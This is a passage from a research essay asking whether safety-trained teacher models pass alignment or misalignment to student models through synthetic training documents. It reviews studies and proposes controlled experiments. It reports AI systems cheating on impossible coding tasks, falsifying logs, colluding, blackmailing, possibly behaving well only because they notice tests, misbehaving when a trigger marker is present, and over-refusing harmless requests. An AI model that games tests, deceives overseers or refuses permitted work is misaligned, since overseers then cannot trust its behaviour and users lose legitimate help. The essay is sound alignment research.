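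Tests of the three models as agents showed no clear pattern. The tests covered secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The student trained on alignment documents was the best at not colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but the worst at verifying a long document. On average, the models did not differ significantly.

As with the 27% result, documents about bad AI seem to have made a model behave better in the chat tests. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made AI alignment more salient to the model. If so, a model that has read a lot about alignment failures may recognize when it is about to commit one, or may learn good conduct faster from reinforcement learning. In support of this, scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning.

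An effect from the teachers would produce the same pattern. Both students were trained on 340 million tokens written by safety-trained teachers, and the baseline was trained on none. If the students picked up some of the teachers' manner, both should beat the baseline on chat tests, where manner affects the score, and the gap between the students trained on good and bad content could shrink as the tests became less like the documents. OpenAI didn't raise or test this possibility. The baseline had no extra training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the teachers, the subject and the extra training itself.

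The agentic results don't favour either explanation, since a careful manner and a heightened awareness of alignment should both have helped there too. OpenAI also mentions a less welcome possibility, that the students may have behaved well because they had become better at noticing tests, as many of the documents describe AI systems under evaluation.

Unlike Tice and colleagues' students, the o4-mini-sized student may share a starting point with one of its teachers, GPT-5 Mini, since both come from OpenAI. If it does, subliminal learning is possible.

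### Experiments since then

Later work supports the view that the content of documents determines the direction of their effect, but it also suggests that documents of this kind influence a model only weakly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on synthetic documents about an invented world where AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs. In one set of documents the dispatchers follow an egalitarian charter, and in the other they minimise costs. The researchers then trained the models on examples where both motives lead to the same choice.

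When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit. The same procedure produced both sets of documents, and neither motive had a noticeably weaker effect. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 practice examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it could still discuss and endorse the charter in conversation. Since so few examples largely overrode the effect of 190 million tokens of explicit documents, a small number might also override a teacher's unintended influence, though an invented charter may be easier to dislodge than a habit present in all of a model's text.

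Several of the researchers behind the original experiment have since used text about misbehaving AI as a safeguard. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave only when a newly invented marker is present. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the marker in the system prompt, and tested it without the marker. On unrelated tests, including an open-ended version of the 4,174 questions, it gave misaligned answers 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model given the same fine-tuning and prompt without training on the documents.

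The result shows that text about bad AI can protect a model if the text explains when the bad behaviour applies. This effect did not hold up reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. The comparison model was again trained on none of the teacher's documents, so part of the benefit could have come from the teacher. O'Brien and colleagues' sample document ends with a researcher's note explaining why the advice is dangerous, the kind of comment a safety-trained assistant might add anyway.

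Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, did include neutral documents written by the same teacher. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution and about as many based on a handbook for careful work that contained no moral values. Both sets came to 45 million tokens and included advice and stories. The researchers trained small LoRA adapters on each set, using base models with up to 8 billion parameters where these were available, and attached the adapters to the finished assistants.

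The adapters trained on the constitution made the assistants better at resisting jailbreaks, while those trained on the handbook made them worse at it and less likely to refuse harmless requests. On this evidence, ordinary prose from a safety-trained teacher makes a student easier to jailbreak, and documents have to be about values to make it more resistant. Lowet and Kurzeja link the weaker resistance to the tendency of harmless fine-tuning to weaken refusals.

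The experiment used no AI-risk text, and its adapters modified assistants that had already learned to refuse, unlike Tice and colleagues' student models. So the result doesn't rule out that a teacher's safety training could protect students when its text is used in pretraining, but it is a reason not to assume such protection when explaining the 27%.

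## Which comparison would separate the teacher from the subject matter?

Tice and colleagues did not train any model on their teachers' writing about other subjects. Adding such a model would improve their experiment more than any other single change, but it would not separate the effect of the teachers' safety training from the effect of the tidy prose that any chat model writes. To separate those effects, a researcher has to vary the writer of the text as well as its subject.

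### Text from before there were teachers

No teacher model influenced the text that people wrote before language models existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of compute on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

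The two base models' training data differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. Talkie's corpus lacks chatbot text and almost all AI-risk text, but it also lacks everything else written since 1930. If the twin schemed more on some test, AI-risk text might be the cause, but so might spam or forum arguments.

The test would also be hard to design, because talkie has no concept of an AI assistant. Its training data may mention the robots that revolt in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, but a question about copying itself to another server would mean little to it. Levine and colleagues had a similar problem with ability tests, and removing questions that were anachronistic for 1930 roughly halved the gap between talkie and its twin. A researcher could ask talkie about a clerk who has made an error in the ledger, but this would test its concept of clerks, not of AI.

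Old text is more useful as a starting point because it contains no chatbot answers. A researcher could train one copy of talkie's base model on a safety-trained teacher's articles about bread and bridges, and another copy on human-written articles about the same subjects. Any difference between the two copies would show how a teacher's writing affects a model that has read almost no text by such teachers.

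The chat version of talkie would not work for this, because Claude helped to train it. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had it answer a range of synthetic prompts and trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

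Talkie's developers warn that AI feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After training with this feedback, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters spoke in listicles, the numbered lists common in web articles. The developers hope eventually to use their own historical base models as judges, so that no modern model is involved.

The listicles suggest that a judge can pass a style on to a student without writing any of the student's text. They don't show whether Claude's values or refusals were passed on too. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, gives some evidence that Claude's feedback did not make the 13-billion-parameter talkie model's prose sound more modern or more like a machine's. The chat version missed the target date by 12.6 years, compared with 30.2 for the base model, and the two scored almost the same for human authenticity,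 32.1 and 32.6.

Another historical model had the same difficulty with chat. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run*, describes a 340-million-parameter model that Trip Venturella trained on 28,035 Victorian books. Venturella tried to teach it conversation with plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, then with dialogue from the books. Neither worked, so Venturella used conversations written by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Mr. Chatterbox therefore learned to chat directly from safety-trained teachers. It is also too weak to be worth testing for character, since Willison found it hard to get a useful answer from it.

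Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went further in *A Language Model from 1913* to keep modern prose out of the chat data for their model, TypewriterLM. Each answer could use only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people checked them. The historical model then learned to write questions and produced them for about 288,000 more answers.

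The version trained on the small set won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a historical model that learned from freely written modern answers. Avoiding a teacher's prose may therefore reduce usefulness only slightly, though TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters, which probably helped. Modern models still selected which question-and-answer pairs to keep. This selection could also transmit traits, since in the subliminal learning experiments a judge's scores alone sometimes passed on a favourite animal.

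Modern text can also get into a historical corpus by accident. Talkie's outputs include facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series that began before 1913 and continued for decades. They warn that modern social values could leak in the same way and would be harder to detect than facts. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems also tend to insert modern facts when transcribing scanned pages.

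Ranke-4B could show how much a change of period matters by itself. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a similar project in Polish, describes it as a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. These dates are all before the first chatbots, so a difference between the versions can't come from a teacher. If their scores on an honesty test differed by 10 points, a 10-point gap between talkie and its twin could come from the change of period alone.

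A less drastic option is to use web text from shortly before ChatGPT. *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes ChronoGPT, a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents chat models with strict cutoffs. The training data of a model with a 2021 cutoff can include text about HAL 9000 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but hardly any chatbot answers. Comparing it with a 2024 model would still confound the two influences, because the public wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT. The 2021 text is a better control on its own, because people almost certainly wrote the AI-risk text in it.

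### Synthetic text without an assistant

A model can write synthetic data without ever being trained as an assistant. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a base model expand its own training data. They found pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trained the base model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. They then gave it documents from the whole corpus and added its output to the training data for a new model.

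In one example, a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego became a rambling essay called "Coffee = Love", with opinions about espresso machines. The essay reads like an ordinary web page and has none of an assistant's usual habits. In the largest experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on real and synthetic documents scored 1.3 points higher on average than one trained only on repeats of the real documents. A model trained on much more real text scored 2.3 points higher than that baseline.

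This method removes both the outside teacher and the safety training. It does not remove AI-risk text, since the new documents cover roughly the same subjects as the old ones. It also adds factual errors, which appeared in 6.5% of the synthetic documents and 1.8% of the real ones. An outside model was used only to measure how similar documents were, and it wrote none of the text.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested only language modelling, knowledge and reasoning, so their results don't show what happens to a student's persona. Their method would still make a good control. A researcher could give the same web pages to the paper's base model and to a safety-trained assistant, have each write a new document from every page, and train a separate student on each model's documents.

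A base model can also learn to write chat data with little training. In *Rethinking Data Synthesis*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 15,000 conversations. They gave it only the word that opens a user's turn, and it wrote both the question and the answer. Adding this data raised a student's average score on six ability measures from about 45.7 to 47.2. A teacher trained on 15,000 of the 300,000 available conversations was more useful than one trained on all of them.

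Other models influenced their teacher, because chat models wrote many of the answers in its training data, TULU v2. But if 15,000 examples are enough, a researcher could instead train a teacher on answers written by people, such as those Databricks employees wrote for Dolly.

A base model is an imperfect substitute for an assistant without safety training, because it also follows instructions less reliably and makes more mistakes. A student trained on its text might score badly on an honesty test because it had learned to write confusingly. A better comparison would use two assistants that differ only in their safety training.

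### Crossing teachers with subjects

A factorial design combines every kind of author with every kind of subject. Here, the authors would be a safety-trained assistant, the same assistant without safety training, its base model, and people. The subjects would be AI-risk text, neutral text about AI (such as an explanation of how speech recognition works), and text that doesn't mention AI.

To make the second assistant, a researcher would post-train the same base model again without the safety examples. If she used the same post-training data as Tice and colleagues, she would also have to remove refusals from the many ChatGPT conversations in that data. Removing the refusal direction from the finished assistant would be quicker, but it would leave the other effects of safety training in place.

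Each cell of the table below shows an invented misbehaviour rate for a separate student, trained on the same web corpus plus an equal amount of extra text. The rates extend the earlier example, in which AI-risk text adds 6 points, a safety-trained teacher subtracts 8, and the interaction subtracts another 3.

| Author of the extra text | AI-risk text | Neutral text about AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
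| Safety-trained assistant | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| Same assistant without safety training | 43% | 38% | 37% |
| Base model | 45% | 40% | 39% |
| People | 46% | 41% | 40% |

Simple subtractions then estimate each effect:

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's safety training | 32 − 37 | −5 |
| Rest of the teacher's post-training | 37 − 39 | −2 |
| Text by a base model instead of people | 39 − 40 | −1 |
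| Risk stories instead of neutral text about AI, when people write both | 46 − 41 | +5 |
| Neutral text about AI instead of no AI, when people write both | 41 − 40 | +1 |
| Interaction of safety training with risk stories | (35 − 33) − (43 − 38) | −3 |

The first three results add up to the teacher's total effect of −8. Matched neutral documents alone would not show that safety training caused only 5 of those 8 points.

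The middle column separates the effect of stories about dangerous AI from the effect of merely mentioning AI. If OpenAI's documents helped by making AI alignment more salient, neutral writing about AI safety research might help too, although an article about speech recognition probably wouldn't.

The comparison only works if all four authors write about the same subjects. One solution is to have each model rewrite the same human-written pages. There should be enough of these pages, since the blocklist Tice and colleagues used removed about 46 billion tokens from the pretraining text, though many of those pages mention AI only in passing. However, a teacher that must stay close to an existing page may show less of its character than one that invents a story, so the experiment could underestimate the teacher's influence.

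The comparison of four teachers in the experiment with pictures of danger also suggests that one assistant can't represent all safety-trained teachers. Repeating the top two rows with a second base model would show whether the result is specific to one model family. The researcher can also check for subliminal learning by running one version in which the students start from the teacher's own base model and another in which they start from scratch.

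### How many models would it take?

Tice and colleagues report a cost of roughly $35,000 per model, so pretraining twelve students would cost about $420,000. Training each student three times with different random seeds would cost $1.26 million.

Repeats matter because two models trained on the same text can still differ by chance, though Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. Suppose the misbehaviour rates of identically trained models have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two such models then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so an apparent 5-point effect of safety training could easily be due to chance.

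The crossed design helps by using each model in several comparisons. Averaged over the three subjects, the safety-trained assistant's students misbehave 33.3% of the time, and its counterpart's students misbehave 39.3% of the time. With three seeds per cell, this 6-point difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so it would rarely arise by chance.

The interaction is harder to measure, because its estimate combines the errors of four cells. With n models per cell, the estimate's standard deviation is 6/√n. A researcher would need about 32 models in each of the four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level. Pretraining all 128 would cost nearly $4.5 million.

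Adding the documents late is far cheaper. Tice and colleagues spent their $35,000 on about 550 billion tokens, or $64 per billion. At that rate, an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, followed by 4 billion tokens of conversations, would cost about $320 per model. All twelve cells with three seeds each would cost around $11,500, and the 128 models for the interaction around $41,000. These estimates leave out preference training and the cost of writing the documents, and they assume a constant price per token, although prices vary between stages.

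The late version can't fully replace pretraining, because the result that might be due to the teachers appeared only in the student trained on stories about bad AI throughout, which had a 27% misalignment rate. A sensible plan would test all twelve cells late, then pretrain four students, one for each pairing of the two assistants with either AI-risk text or text without AI. One run of each would cost $140,000.

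The comparison also needs a control for post-training. A character learned in pretraining may not show without similar post-training, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments. But if all the students are post-trained on ChatGPT's answers, the differences between them may shrink. The researcher could post-train two copies of each base model, one on an assistant's answers and the other on answers written by people.

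### Testing each part of the persona

Each of the four parts of an aligned persona needs its own test.

| Part | Test | What could mislead, and a check |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Open questions about what the model is and how it would behave | The student may repeat a stock phrase. Ask indirectly as well, and compare the answers with its conduct. |
| Refusals | SORRY-Bench for harmful requests, and XSTest for harmless ones that sound dangerous | The student may refuse anything alarming. Report both rates. |
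| Stated values | Rankings of values, and dilemmas with written options | The student may recognise a chat model's phrasing. Have people write half of the options. |
| Actions | A simulated job in which honesty would cost the student its assigned goal | The student may be unable to do the job. Check that it succeeds when honesty costs nothing. |

Testing whether a student refuses harmless requests is the best way to tell alignment from caution. Suppose two students each refuse 85% of harmful requests. One also refuses 4% of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, while the other refuses 40%. The second student has learned to avoid alarming words and may have no better judgement about harm than before.

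The actions test is the hardest to run on small students. Tice and colleagues note that their models lack the skills for long tasks with tools. A late-stage experiment could use a much larger base model, such as the 120-billion-parameter model in O'Brien and colleagues' work, because it wouldn't require pretraining a new model.

If Claude scores the students' open-ended answers, it may give higher scores to those that sound like Claude. A researcher could have another model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before scoring, much as the experimenters used "caveman" English to study self-identification. The researcher should also have people score a sample of the answers.

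### Estimating a dataset's push before training

Persona vectors could show which datasets are worth an expensive test. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2025 as directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, such as being evil or flattering the user.

*Persona Matters* (2026), which applies the method to students' short answers, explains how to find one. Researchers ask a model 20 questions, once with instructions that encourage the trait and once with instructions that encourage its opposite. A second model discards answers that don't show the intended trait or don't make sense. The researchers then average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other.

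To estimate how a dataset would push a student, they can compare the teacher's answers with the ones the student would have given anyway:

push = mean[(a(x, y) − a(x, y₀)) · v] / SD[a(x, y₀) · v]

x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer and y₀ is the untrained student's own answer. The term a(x, y) is the student's average activation as it processes y, and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. The product of a(x, y) and v, called the projection, measures how far the activations point in the direction of the trait. Dividing by the standard deviation (SD) of the student's own projections puts different traits on a comparable scale. The formula is adapted from one in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) that compares a model's answers before and after training.

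In an invented example, the student's own answers have an average projection of 2.0 on the "evil" vector, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A safety-trained teacher's answers average 1.8, so their push is (1.8 − 2.0)/0.5 = −0.4. If the same teacher without safety training averages 2.0, its push is zero, and the difference suggests that safety training matters. The calculation requires no model training, so a researcher could do it for all twelve cells in an afternoon.

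The evidence that such estimates work is encouraging but limited. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training data that moved Qwen2.5-14B further along the "evil" vector consistently produced more evil behaviour after fine-tuning. Answers written in an evil character moved it much further than answers containing bad health advice. But the movement was measured using activations from the fine-tuned model, so it is weaker evidence that a forecast made before training would work. These datasets were also deliberately harmful, and a safety-trained teacher's article about soup would presumably move a student much less.

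The result can depend on which model processes the text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* measured how far one fine-tuned model had moved along an "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with the usual assistant character. The shift was −0.06 standard deviations when the original model processed the answers and about −0.63 when the fine-tuned model did. The paper cautions against treating the named directions as independent psychological assessments.

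Persona vectors may not work well in lightly trained models either. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from successive checkpoints of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model and applied them to a later, instruction-tuned version. For one trait, vectors from checkpoints between 29 billion and 1.25 trillion tokens had no significant effect, but one from the checkpoint at 2.97 trillion tokens did. Tice and colleagues' models were trained on only 550 billion tokens.

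The same method can track changes during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures a model's position along several trait directions at every checkpoint, using 115 neutral prompts. This might help explain the sudden fall in misalignment that Tice and colleagues saw early in midtraining. If the model's position on traits such as deceit stayed the same while its misalignment score fell, the model had more likely just learned to handle multiple-choice questions.

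### What each hypothesis predicts

The main hypotheses predict different patterns in the crossed design:

| Hypothesis | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Safety-trained teachers pass on an aligned persona | Their students behave better than those of the same assistant without safety training, even when the text doesn't mention AI. All four parts improve, and refusals of harmless requests stay rare. |
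| Safety-trained teachers pass on a misaligned persona | Their students behave worse than the counterpart's, even on text without AI, and the damage goes beyond weaker refusals. |
| Teachers pass on caution | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together, while actions don't change. |
| Teachers pass on only style | Students write like their teachers, but the two assistants' students do equally well on every part once the answers have the same style. |
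| AI-risk text makes models misbehave | Risk stories do more harm than neutral text about AI for every author, including people. |
| Teachers weaken the risk stories they write | Risk stories do less harm when the safety-trained assistant writes them than when its counterpart does. |
| The direction depends on conditions | The difference between the two assistants' students changes sign with the training stage, the amount of text or the student's starting point. |

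Several of these could be true at once, as they are in the invented table.

Two more models would help explain the 27% score, which compares with 35% for the unfiltered model. Both would be trained on documents by the original teachers, in the original amounts and throughout training, but one set would discuss AI neutrally and the other would not mention it. If both models scored about 27%, the most likely cause would be the teachers' manner, or at least something common to all their prose. If only the model trained on neutral AI documents scored about 27%, familiarity with the subject would be a better explanation. If both scored near 35%, the stories about misbehaving AI must themselves have made post-training more effective, unless the original result was a fluke of a single training run.
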